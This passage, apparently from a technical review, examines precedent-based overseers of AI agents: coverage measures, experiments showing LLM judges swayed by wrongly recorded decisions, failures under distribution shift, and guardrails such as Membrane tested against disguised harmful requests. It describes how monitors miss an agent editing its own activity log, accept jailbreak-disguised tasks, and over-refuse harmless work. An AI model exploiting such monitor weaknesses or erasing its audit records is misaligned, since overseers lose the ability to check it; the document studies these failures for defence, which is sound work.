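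Six landmark cases settled nearly every possible case under this rule. They did not settle the case of a 76-year-old with five earlier offences, for example, because the oldest person with a comparable record was 75. The researchers closed all such gaps by treating every age above 99 as a single value and adding one case, a person of that age with four earlier offences who the rule predicts will reoffend. The same prediction then holds *a fortiori* for everyone younger with at least as many offences.

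The Churn data have the opposite weakness. They are 95.6% consistent, but 86% of the cases are landmarks, so the cases rarely bear on one another. A store can easily avoid contradictions if its precedents settle few other cases. The result also depends on the statistical method used to decide which outcome each feature favours. With a simpler method, the same data had 1,259 landmarks and were only 59.2% consistent.

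A simplified version of the welfare data shows how a store can cover every possible case and still give wrong outcomes. The benefit helps pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. Greater distance therefore helps some applicants and counts against others, but the model has to treat it as always favouring the same outcome. The resulting store forced a refusal for every possible applicant, including everyone who qualified.

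When van Woerkom and colleagues left out distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the rule to match, the full welfare data became 100% consistent. They then used a program to complete the store. It searched for a combination of facts that no precedent settled, used the rule to get the right answer, added the case and searched again. The finished store needed only 19 landmarks to settle every possible case. An office could use the same search to find its unsettled patterns, but it has no formula for the answers, so its reviewers would have to decide each one. The Dutch national police already use a version of this *a fortiori* model to help people classify web shops.

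### Coverage of expected cases

Logical coverage gives the same weight to a pattern that occurs every day as to one that never occurs. It also requires a list of factors, which an overseer such as AgentAuditor does not have. Researchers in case-based reasoning instead looked at the problems a system was likely to meet and measured how many its stored cases could solve. They call this the system's *competence*.

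Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, wanted to know which cases a system can delete when its store grows too large to search quickly. They defined the coverage of a single case as the set of problems that it can solve, and the *reachability* of a problem as the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list all future problems, so they used the store itself as a sample. If one stored case can solve another, they assumed that it can also solve future problems like that one. They then sorted the cases into four categories:

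- A *pivotal* case is one that no other stored case can solve, so deleting it leaves a gap.
- An *auxiliary* case covers only problems that some other case also covers, and that other case covers more besides.
- *Support* cases form a group in which every case covers the same problems, so the system needs to keep just one of them.
- A *spanning* case connects areas that other cases already cover.

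Smyth and Keane's method deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort.

Smyth and Keane tested their method for deleting cases on a system that valued houses. The system began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. As it worked through the problems, it stored new cases until it held 75, and then had to delete one for each it added. By the end, a system that deleted cases at random could solve 86% of the problems, and one that kept the cases that had saved the most work could solve only 80%. With Smyth and Keane's method, the system could still solve all of them.

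The poor result for keeping the most useful cases suggests that deleting precedents the overseer rarely retrieves is risky. A pivotal case is usually an outlier, so it may seem useless until a problem arrives that no other case can solve. In the house-price store, 20 of the 50 cases were pivotal, 5 were auxiliary and 25 formed seven support groups. The 20 pivotal cases and one from each group, 27 in all, would have given full competence. In a second experiment with different limits on the store's size, Smyth and Keane's method reached about 90% competence with slightly more than 25 cases, while the two older methods reached about 60%.

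AgentAuditor does nearly the reverse, keeping only typical cases. Smyth and Keane's method would probably classify a decision to block an edit to the agent's activity log as pivotal and protect it. But the COMPAS data show that outliers can also do the most damage. The method would protect a mistaken decision about an unusual case as well as a correct one, so a person should check the pivotal cases before relying on them.

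Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, described a way to measure each case's contribution more finely. They divide the credit for solving a problem equally among all the cases that can solve it:

relative coverage(c) = Σ 1 / |reachability(p)|

The sum runs over every problem p that case c covers, and |reachability(p)| is the number of cases that can solve p. In an example by Mathew and Chakraborti (2016), a case covers one problem that two cases can solve and another that three can solve, so it scores 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83. If no other case could solve either problem, it would score 2.

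To find a small store with the same coverage, Smyth and McKenna repeatedly pick the case that covers the most problems and set aside everything it covers, until nothing remains. They call the chosen cases the *footprint*. The footprint also reduces the work of keeping the measure up to date, which normally requires a program to compare each new case with every stored one. In a store of 1,400 package holidays, the program made about a fifth as many comparisons when it compared each new case with the footprint first, and then only with cases related to the nearest matches.

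These measures depend on what counts as solving a problem. In Smyth and McKenna's experiments, a problem counted as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case was above a set threshold. That may be reasonable for holidays, since a customer who wants a week in Spain will probably be content with something close to it. But it is a weak test for an overseer, which may need to treat two very similar deletions differently. The office would do better to count a target case as covered only if the overseer's decision, based on the precedents it retrieved, matches a reviewer's independent decision.

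A store also always covers its own cases, since each one perfectly matches its own facts. Comparing stored cases with one another shows which are redundant, but not what share of next month's requests the store will settle. To estimate that share, the office needs requests that arrived after it built the store, decided by people who have not seen the overseer's verdicts.

### Cases outside the factors or the sample

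Logical coverage includes only patterns made from listed factors. Suppose reviewers compare the number of blocking and allowing factors, and the office has the 35 precedents that settle all 64 patterns under that method. Its measured coverage would be 100%. But the precedents would still require the overseer to allow the edit to the activity log, and that mistake would count as a settled case.

If the office then added B4, a factor for actions that change a record people use to check the agent, the number of patterns would double to 128. This example assumes that none of the 35 earlier cases had B4. The 64 patterns without B4 would stay settled. Of the 64 patterns with B4, 22 would still be forced, because they would be blocked even without B4 and another blocking factor only strengthens the case for a block. The other 42, including the log edit, would become open. Coverage would fall from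 100% to 67%, even though the overseer had become safer. Rewarding staff for high coverage would therefore discourage them from adding the factors the office needs most.

Empirical coverage depends on the sample in the same way. Smyth and Keane say that their method works only if the stored cases are a good guide to future problems. If the office collected its cases while the agent could only edit and delete files, a test on more requests from the same period might show that the store covers nearly all of them. That test would not measure how well the store covers requests made once the agent can also send email.

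Deleting redundant cases can make the problem worse. Ten precedents about shared folders may all cover the same requests today, so the office keeps one. But one of the deleted precedents might have been the only one that mentioned people outside the company, which would matter if the agent later gained access to folders that clients can also open. The office can reduce this risk by moving redundant precedents to an archive that the overseer does not search. Reviewers can then restore them when the work changes.

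## Do language models use precedents as intended?

A language model that reads precedents in its prompt can depart from them, unlike a program that applies the formal tests. Ideally, the model would use a precedent's facts to judge whether it applies and, if so, lean towards the recorded decision. To test whether models do this, Yao and colleagues changed the decisions and the facts separately.

### Changing the recorded decisions

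Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty, as five or six numbered criteria each. One researcher wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each one four times without precedents, and the researchers kept the 65 requests that it approved one, two or three times.

For each request, the researcher wrote six near-copies by changing between one and five details. Under the policy, the facts supported approval in three near-copies and denial in the other three. The model saw one group of three as precedents, with all three marked as approved, all three marked as denied, or no decisions shown. The facts of the request itself never changed, and the model was instructed to decide by applying the written criteria to them.

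In the Steam example, the customer who had played for three hours complained that an update had removed the game's advertised online mode. The three precedents that supported denial involved the same complaint, but one concerned in-game currency, another came from a player with a ban, and the third came from someone who had played for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when these precedents were marked as denied, and in all six when they were marked as approved. One of its explanations for approving referred to "similar past cases".

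The table gives the percentage of decisions in which DeepSeek approved the request, across all 65 requests with six tries at each. Without precedents, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decisions | Precedents' facts support approval | Precedents' facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| Hidden | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| All denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the decisions from deny to approve raised approval by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. The same change raised approval by 32.7 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate experiment with 34 requests to fictional organisations, approval rose by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

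Precedents are supposed to have some pull of this kind. The worrying figure is the 73.6% in the top right, where the precedents recorded approvals that their own facts did not justify, such as a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. DeepSeek approved more requests in this condition than in any other, although a careful reader might have suspected a mistake in the records.

The effect also occurred on requests that were not difficult for a model. Luna's verdict on each of 45 of the 65 requests never varied when it decided them without precedents, but the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those requests by 27.2 points. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 points to 37.5. But it also made the model stricter, cutting approval without precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may explain part of the reduction.

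### Why approvable precedents lowered approval

The middle row of the table shows the effect of the facts alone. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often when the precedents' facts supported approval than when they supported denial. The difference was 21.0 points for Luna. A precedent's facts therefore pushed the verdict in the opposite direction from its decision.

As a result, the facts of a correctly decided precedent partly counteract its decision. When the precedents had approvable facts and were marked as approved, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of the requests, fewer than with no precedents. Most of the effect came from approvable precedents, which lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned no cases. Deniable precedents raised it by 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

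One explanation is that the model infers what the request lacks. The approvable near-copies in the Steam example all involved less than two hours of play, the limit for a guaranteed refund, so a request with three hours stands out. The other explanation is a *contrast bias*, in which seeing strong cases raises the model's standard for approval, regardless of what the new request lacks. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models similarly gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

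If the missing detail is decisive under the policy, noticing it is good reasoning, and the drop in approval would be a correction. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. By consensus they approved 19, denied 20 and found too little information to decide one. A correction should have lowered approval mainly on the 20 requests that people denied. But the difference between the two kinds of facts was 23.3 points on those requests and 24.6 on the ones people approved. On the requests people approved, approvable precedents moved DeepSeek away from the human answer.

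The samples are too small to show that the two effects are equal, but the effect on approvable requests is clear, with a 95% interval from 10.5 to 40.4 points. The push therefore does more than correct errors, but it could still come from inference, because a model might detect a missing detail and treat it as decisive when it is not decisive under the policy. To distinguish inference from a contrast bias, experimenters would need precedents that qualify for approval under a rule unrelated to anything the target lacks. Such precedents would still lower approval if the push came from a contrast bias, but would have no effect if it came from inference. Yao and colleagues did not have such precedents for most of their requests.

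A similar effect could make the office's overseer too strict. Suppose reviewers have allowed three deletions of shared folders, each with a backup made an hour earlier. A new request has a backup from the previous day, which the reviewers would also accept. The recorded decisions should make the overseer more likely to allow the deletion, but it may instead block it because the backup is older than those in the earlier cases.

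### Precedents that resemble the request less

Few precedent stores contain three near-copies of every new case. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek near-copies of either the request at hand or a different request under the same policy.

| Effect on approval, in points | Own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the decisions from deny to approve | +42.7 | +9.0 |
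| Approvable facts instead of deniable ones, decisions hidden | −29.0 | −22.3 |

The effect of the recorded decisions fell by almost four-fifths, to a level barely distinguishable from zero. The effect of the facts fell by about a quarter, which could be due to chance.

A model should rely less on a precedent that is less like the target case, so the weaker influence of past decisions is reasonable. The problem is that the precedents' facts did not lose influence in the same way. This suggests that on an unfamiliar case, an overseer might get little guidance from what people decided, while the facts of whichever cases it retrieved still shift its verdict.

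However, the experiment does not prove this. The other request fell under the same policy, so it was hardly unfamiliar, and its near-copies often relied on the same rules. The two sets of precedents also differed in other ways besides their similarity to the target, and the experiment tested only DeepSeek. The size of the drop may also depend on the precedents. On the fictional policies, changing the precedents' decisions still moved approval by 15 to 23 points when the precedents were other clear cases under the same policy.

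An agent's earlier requests in the same session might have a similar influence, even without retrieval. In a run with 32 of the requests, DeepSeek decided three clear cases before the target request in the same conversation. It approved the target 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but this difference could easily be chance. The file-deleting model that Tian and colleagues studied made the opposite mistake by repeating its own earlier approval, so it remains unclear whether earlier approvals in a session tend to make later ones more or less likely.

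### Clear cases

Precedents had less influence on cases that DeepSeek already decided consistently. Yao and colleagues took 72 cases from outside the selected group, mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, and showed each with near-copies of a different request as precedents. Changing the precedents' recorded decisions raised approval by 4.0 points, just short of statistical significance, compared with 11.5 points for the 65 close calls under the same conditions.

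Whether a mistake is an approval or a denial matters for safety. In this test, changing the recorded decisions had practically no effect (−0.3 points) on cases that DeepSeek always denied when it had no precedents. On cases it always approved, the estimated effect was 9.8 points, with a wide margin of error. An overseer with the same tendencies would seldom allow a clearly dangerous action because of a few wrong approvals in its store of precedents. But this test used precedents from other requests, which had only a small effect even on close calls. A wrongly decided precedent that is nearly identical to the new request could do more damage, as Luna's results suggest.

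A further test used 24 requests whose answers a program could compute, such as whether a return came within 14 days. DeepSeek answered 79.9% correctly without precedents, 93.8% with correctly decided precedents and 81.2% when the precedents' decisions were reversed. The gap between correct and reversed decisions was not significant, but the pattern is encouraging because correct precedents seemed to help with the arithmetic and reversed ones did no visible harm.

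### Checking stored decisions before using them

If a wrong decision in the store can change a new verdict, an overseer could check each retrieved case before relying on it. Yao and colleagues used a second model call to decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored decision. The new decision replaced the stored one in the prompt. They tried DeepSeek and Haiku as the checker. In a version that used less compute, the checker decided all three cases together, then reviewed separately only those it was unsure about or that matched the request especially closely.

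The experimenters deliberately reversed up to half of the decisions in a store of 468 cases. Their planned score measured how far the verdicts on 34 close calls moved toward any errors in the decisions that DeepSeek saw. With a quarter of the stored decisions reversed at random, the score was 15.7 points without checking and between 7.8 and 10.8 with it. Checking reduced the score by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the planned 70%, and each estimate was also consistent with no reduction.

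The planned score counted the checker's own mistakes as well as the reversed decisions. Yao and colleagues therefore added an analysis that measured only movement toward the reversed decisions. The table shows the results when a quarter of the stored decisions were reversed, either at random or among the cases the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
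|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions, unchecked | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts with the decisions hidden | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions checked separately by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Decisions checked separately by Haiku | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

On this measure, checking removed most of the effect. Simply telling the model to work out the past decisions again helped little when the errors were in the most relevant cases. Deciding the request four times and taking the majority also helped little, because all four attempts used the same wrong decisions. But the researchers added this analysis to the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the missed target. The measure is also imprecise, because in the last row, verdicts made without any precedents still appeared to move towards errors that the model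 never saw.

The test probably favoured the checkers, or at least DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already decided most of the stored cases the intended way twice, and one fixed rule settled the rest. The office's store would contain harder cases, including some where reviewers had to choose between two reasonable answers. If a checker replaced those answers with its own, the overseer would no longer be following decisions made by people. It would be safer to keep the stored decision and alert a reviewer whenever the checker disagrees.

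### Which differences matter?

Refund requests are short and the verdict is a single word, so they reveal little about how a model compares two cases. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) studied that comparison in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, using CATO's 26 trade secret factors. They gave six language models pairs of invented cases, each with four factors, and set three tasks with 253 problems each.

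The first task was to list every distinction between the two cases, and all six models solved every problem.

In the second task, the models also received CATO's hierarchy and had to say whether an advocate could emphasise or downplay a distinction. Some links in this version of the hierarchy are weak, and a strong opposing factor can block their support. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65%.

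The third task was to find all the *significant* distinctions, those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. Accuracy fell to 11–34% for models that reason before answering, and a version of Qwen3 that does not reason first solved none of the problems. In one problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b misclassified a difference as significant because it missed another factor in the precedent that supported the same broad concern.

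The scoring was strict and counted a list with one error as completely wrong. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, the gap between the first and third tasks matters for any overseer that distinguishes precedents. A model may notice that a folder has a backup and that the documents belong to colleagues, yet misjudge which of these facts justifies a different outcome.

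The experimenters got the correct answers from a program that applied fixed rules. An office that has written down its factors and how they relate could also use such a program for this step, and use the language model only to read the request and identify the factors.

### Inventing common ground

A model can also claim a similarity that does not exist. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (May 2025), Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked eight models to write three-step arguments like HYPO's. Each model received a new case and two precedents, with about 12 factors each. A separate model, GPT-4.1, extracted the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and a program compared them with that case's actual factors.

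When there was something to argue about, the models seldom attributed factors to cases that lacked them. In the standard test, false attributions ranged from 0.4% of the number of real factors in the three cases for GPT-4o to 8.6% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. Each set of cases had about 36 real factors, so GPT-4o made roughly one false attribution in every eight arguments and the DeepSeek model made roughly three in every argument. Typically, the model assigned a real factor to the wrong case.

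Omissions were much more frequent. GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the available factors and GPT-4o mini only 42%. The missing factor, like an overlooked backup, may be the reason to distinguish the precedent.

In the hardest test, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the models were instructed to say so and stop. The table shows how often they did.

| Model | Declined to argue (% of 30 cases) |
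|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 56.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 23.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o mini | 0.0 |

In one failure, the DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors. It then claimed that the new case and the precedent both involved security measures and a defendant who knew the information was confidential. More often, the models cited factors that were present in one case or another and wrote as if these supported a comparison. A reviewer who checked only whether each stated fact was true would have missed this problem.

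All eight models are now old, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini suggests that models get better at declining as their general ability improves. Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, proposed a method in which several agents reflect on an argument, partly to make models better at declining. Where cases come with lists of factors, a program can provide a simpler safeguard by checking for shared factors before the model writes anything, but an overseer such as AgentAuditor has no such lists.

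Such a program would need a reliable way to find factors in ordinary text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect all 26 factors almost perfectly from the internal activity of three small models as they read short passages. However, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well, so that activity may have reflected typical wording rather than legal meaning.

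Single features of the models' activity were less precise. In two of the three models, the same feature was the best one for both "available from public sources" and "disclosed by the plaintiff in a public forum". CATO treats these as separate factors, since information can be public without the plaintiff having disclosed it. A language model wrote the passages, mostly to express one factor each, but a real request may combine several factors in less predictable words.

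### Does the cited precedent explain the verdict?

When an overseer explains a decision, it will often name the precedent it supposedly followed. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authorities they name. When told to name the governing authority, seven open models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers.

In one test, models read excerpts from US court decisions and chose which of five statements gave the court's holding (its ruling on the legal question). When the experimenters replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", between 0% and 22% of answers changed, depending on the model. This is only weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent, because the rest of the excerpt stayed the same, and a model that relied on the precedent's content would be right to give the same answer under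 a different name.

A test with confidentiality agreements provides stronger evidence, although it concerns contract terms instead of precedents. Sadhu and colleagues asked the models whether an agreement contained a particular obligation, then asked about an unrelated one. The correct answer changed for 12 agreements, but the models changed their answers for only 50% to 67% of these. Some of these failures were ordinary error, since the models' accuracy on the main set of agreements was between 58% and 77%. Even so, models that named the right obligation often did not apply it correctly.

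The refund experiments show the reverse problem, in which precedents affect a verdict without appearing in the explanation. The recorded decisions changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points, yet only 48 of its 2,340 explanations repeated a detail found only in the precedents. That count misses general phrases such as "similar past cases", and the prompt asked the model to cite the policy's criteria. Still, an auditor reading those explanations would mostly have found references to the policy and could easily have concluded that the precedents made little difference.

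Researchers disagree about how far to trust models' explanations in general, partly because different ways of testing them give different results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates of faithful reasoning from 69.7% to 82.6%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour. It also notes that many older tests relied on misleading cues that frontier models increasingly resist.

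Changing the precedents gives more direct evidence of how a particular overseer uses them than reading its explanations does. Class-RAG's developers tested their moderation system by reversing the labels on its stored examples. The office could similarly take a sample of target cases and reverse the decisions on the retrieved precedents, then hide the precedents, then replace them with unrelated ones. Each version needs several runs, because DeepSeek changed about 15% of its verdicts on close calls even when given the same precedents again. If reversing a cited precedent's decision makes no difference across those runs, the precedent probably didn't decide the case.

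## What happens when new cases differ from the stored ones?

An overseer can use its precedents as its designers intended and still decide wrongly if the precedents don't suit the new case. Most of the tests described so far were unlikely to expose this problem because their stored and new cases came from the same source.

The cases in the office could change if the staff gave the agent an email account, asked it to handle new kinds of files, or adopted a stricter policy on deletion. These changes cause different failures, and adding more precedents fixes only some of them.

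### Four ways a precedent can fail

The simplest failure is that the store has nothing close to the new case. Suppose the agent gets an email account, and a user asks it to send a folder of contracts to a client. All the stored cases involve editing, copying or deleting files. The closest is a request to copy a folder to another drive, which a reviewer allowed. That decision has no bearing on whether the client may see the contracts, so a person needs to decide the first few cases of this type.

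A precedent can also resemble a new case only on the surface. A reviewer once let the agent delete a user's own old drafts, which had a backup. Now a user asks it to delete a colleague's old drafts, which also have a backup. The two records could match in nearly every word, so a search by embedding would rank the precedent as an excellent match. A program that compared factors would leave the case open, because the office has a factor for the difference, B2 (other people's data).

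No factor represents the decisive feature of the edit to the activity log, so the edit looks identical to the spelling correction that a reviewer allowed. Storing more spelling corrections would not help distinguish the two.

Finally, the norm itself can change. Suppose the office decides that every permanent deletion now needs a manager's approval. A user then asks the agent to delete some old drafts, in the same words as before and again with a backup. The reviewer decided the precedent correctly at the time, but following it is now a mistake. Machine-learning researchers use the term *concept drift* for this kind of change in the right answers to the same cases.

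The table compares the four cases, with invented similarities. A reviewer allowed the action in all four precedents.

| New case | Closest precedent | Text similarity | Same factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email contracts to a client | Copy a folder to another drive | 0.55 | No |
| Delete a colleague's old drafts | Delete the user's own old drafts | 0.97 | No |
| Shorten text files, including the log | Correct the spelling in a document | 0.90 | Yes |
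| Delete the user's own old drafts, under the new policy | Delete the user's own old drafts | 1.00 | Yes |

A minimum similarity of 0.8 would catch only the email request. Comparing factors would also catch the colleague's drafts. Neither check would catch the log edit or the outdated precedent.

### When does a close match justify the same verdict?

Nearest-neighbour retrieval always returns a stored case, so finding a precedent is no evidence that it applies. A short distance between the new case and the precedent is better evidence, but only if small changes in a case cause only small changes in what reviewers would decide.

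Let q(x) be the share of reviewers who would block case x, and let d be the distance between the target case x and the precedent x′. Verdicts vary smoothly if there is a constant L such that, for every pair of cases,

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L × d.

If every reviewer would block the precedent, at most a share L × d of them would allow the target, so an overseer that copies the precedent's decision is wrong with probability at most L × d. If a share e of reviewers would have decided the precedent differently, the limit rises to e + L × d.

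For example, let d be 1 minus the cosine similarity, and let L be 2. The arguable deletion had a similarity of 0.93 to the shared-folder precedent, so d is 0.07, L × d is 0.14, and at most 14% of reviewers would disagree with copying the decision. At a similarity of 0.5, L × d is 1, and the bound is useless because every reviewer could disagree.

Nobody knows the value of L. If all reviewers would allow deleting the user's own drafts and block deleting the colleague's, then q changes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.03, and L must be at least 33. Because the same L has to hold for every pair of cases, this one pair makes the bound useless for any similarity of 0.97 or less. Testing more pairs can raise the office's estimate of L but never lower it, and the office can never be sure that it has found the worst pair.

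If the overseer compares only factors, the bound fails for the log edit. The distance between the log edit and the spelling correction is then zero, but the right verdicts differ, so no value of L is large enough. The bound also fails when the norm changes, because the stored decision no longer reflects what reviewers would decide today.

New precedents reduce the distance between future cases and their nearest stored match, which helps most when the store had nothing close. They help less when a small difference reverses the verdict. In those cases, the office needs either many similar precedents for each verdict or a measure of similarity that gives more weight to the facts that decide the verdict.

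### Adding examples from outside

An early experiment at Meta shows how much new examples can help. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system that judges prompts for image generators. Its verdicts come from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is small and old by current standards, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

The original store had 7,050 prompts, about half safe and half unsafe, which a clustering program had picked as typical of a larger training set. A bigger model wrote an explanation for each label. For every new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, however distant they are.

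Chen and colleagues scored the system by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags. The score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. On test prompts from the same dataset as the stored cases, the system scored 1.000, as did the same base model trained without retrieval.

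With the original store, the system scored 0.229 on an outside dataset called I2P++. This dataset mixes unsafe prompts with about five times as many ordinary photo captions, so a random ranking would score about 0.16. An older and much smaller classifier scored 0.361. The system's perfect score on familiar prompts therefore did not predict its near failure on I2P++.

The researchers then added 1,691 outside examples to the store without retraining the model, and the score rose to 0.791, a large gain for a change that takes minutes or hours. However, the added examples came from other parts of I2P++ and a second dataset, and the test prompts came from the same two datasets. The experiment therefore shows that a store can be updated to handle a new kind of prompt once somebody has collected and labelled examples of it, but not how the system would do on a third kind.

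The gain may also overstate what the system learned about harm. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are photo captions and all the unsafe ones come from another collection. A model shown examples of each could score well by recognising the style of a caption.

Chen and colleagues also altered the prompts in eight ways, such as by adding typing errors. The average score over the original and altered prompts rose from 0.235 to 0.677. One of the paper's tables gives 0.912 instead of 0.677, but this is a misprint, since the individual scores in that table average 0.68. The average score also varied with the size of the store.

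| Outside examples added | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the total gain. The researchers again used clustering to choose typical examples, so these were not a random sample. Even so, an office facing a new kind of request could reasonably start with a small, varied set.

The system averaged 0.303 without retrieved examples and 0.235 with examples from the original store. The second outside dataset shows the same pattern, with 0.932 without examples and 0.914 with them. The differences are small, but they suggest that using precedents unlike the new case can be slightly worse than using none.

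In another test, the researchers reversed every label in the original store and removed the explanations. The system then changed its verdict on 99.49% of safe prompts, calling them unsafe, but on only 12.29% of unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model's safety training, which taught it to recognise harmful content regardless of the examples.

When a norm changes, a stricter policy could take effect as soon as the developers relabel the relevant precedents, but a more lenient one might have little effect until they also retrain the model. This difference is probably smaller for office deletions, which safety training hardly covers.

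### Storing the harmless neighbour too

Adding examples of harm has a drawback, which is that the overseer may start to block harmless requests that resemble them. *Membrane* describes a guardrail that counters this by putting both sides of the boundary in one entry. A model writes each entry from a pair of cases, one harmful and one harmless but superficially similar. The entry states when to block and when to allow. For the log edit, the office might store an entry like this:

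- Block the edit if it removes anything from a record that people use to check the agent.
- Allow the edit if it only shortens the user's own notes.

Such an entry is closer to a small rule than to a precedent, because it records the lesson of the two cases in a model's words. Each entry also describes the general method behind a harmful request, so it can apply to requests on other topics.

For a new request, an embedding search retrieves more entries than the guardrail needs. A language model then marks each entry as applicable, possibly applicable or not applicable, and the program drops those marked not applicable. Unlike AgentAuditor, the system can therefore reject a poor match before the final judgment.

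Membrane's developers tested it on harmful requests that other programs had disguised with six published methods. One set of requests was for a chat model and the other was for an agent with tools. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart. Their F1 score combines H, the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and A, the share of harmless requests that it accepts:

F1 = 2HA / (H + A).

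This differs from the F1 in the AgentAuditor tests, which did not directly count the harmless cases that a judge got right.

In the main test, the developers built the store from examples of these methods and then froze it. The guardrail's F1 score ranged from 85.0 to 98.1 for the chat model and from 60.5 to 93.0 for the agent, better than every rival on all six methods. It wrongly refused 3–6% of harmless requests to the chat model and 7–14% of harmless tasks given to the agent, where rivals refused 27–85%. However, the protected agent accepted 53% of the harmful tasks that used the hardest method.

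The low false refusal rate for agents also depended on which model Membrane was protecting. In a test with Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model in the main test, 35–48% of harmless agent tasks ended in a refusal. Without Membrane, the model refused none of them. An office that changed its agent's model would therefore need to test the overseer again, even if the requests stayed the same.

### New kinds of attack

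To test Membrane on unfamiliar methods, the developers built a store from requests that used one method and tried it on requests that used each of the others. For the chat model, F1 averaged 80.8, or 87% of the 92.8 it averaged when the stored and new requests used the same method. For the agent, F1 averaged 69.5, or 88% of its same-method average of 79.0.

Experience with one method clearly helped the chat model against others but may have added nothing for the agent, even though those percentages look equally good. In a separate experiment, the same guardrail without any store scored 60.5 for the chat model and 71.5 for the agent. The comparison is inexact because these averages include undisguised requests.

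The developers also tested a store that keeps learning. For each of the six methods, they built a store from the other five, then sent the guardrail a stream of requests that used the missing method. The guardrail judged each request before learning from it. The table compares results for the frozen and updating stores at the end of the stream, averaged over the six methods.

| | Frozen store | Updating store |
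|---|---|---|
| Chat model: harmful requests accepted | 23.5% | 12.7% |
| Chat model: harmless requests refused | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Chat model: F1 | 84.8 | 90.9 |
| Agent: harmful requests accepted | 43.6% | 20.0% |
| Agent: harmless requests refused | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Agent: F1 | 68.8 | 82.2 |

F1 rose by more than the margin of error in 11 of the 12 streams. False refusals also rose in 11 of the 12, and roughly doubled on average for the agent. In the worst case, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The F1 gains already account for these extra refusals, but staff whose harmless work the overseer blocks may weigh the trade-off differently.

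The updating store had favourable conditions. Half of the requests in each stream were harmful. All of the harmful requests used the new method, and the benchmark supplied a harmless counterpart for each. A real office might see one such request in a month and would have to write the counterpart itself. The store's figures also come from the end of the stream, so they leave out the harmful requests that the system accepted while it was still learning.

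A second model supplied the feedback by reviewing the results. Replacing its judgments with the benchmark's correct answers changed the chat model's final F1 by at most 1.6 points, so errors in the feedback had little effect here. But these requests had fairly clear answers, and a reviewing model might do worse on cases people disagree about.

### Which parts of the design matter?

The separate experiment added Membrane's parts one at a time, using a slightly different version of the system. One step used a store of plain past requests with the guardrail's verdicts, which is close to a basic precedent store. The table gives error rates in percent.

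| What the guardrail could consult | Chat: harmful accepted | Chat: harmless refused | Agent: harmful accepted | Agent: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Past requests with verdicts | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Entries about harm only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Two-sided entries, without paired cases | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Two-sided entries, from paired cases | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
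| The same, with the relevance check | 11.2 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 14.0 |

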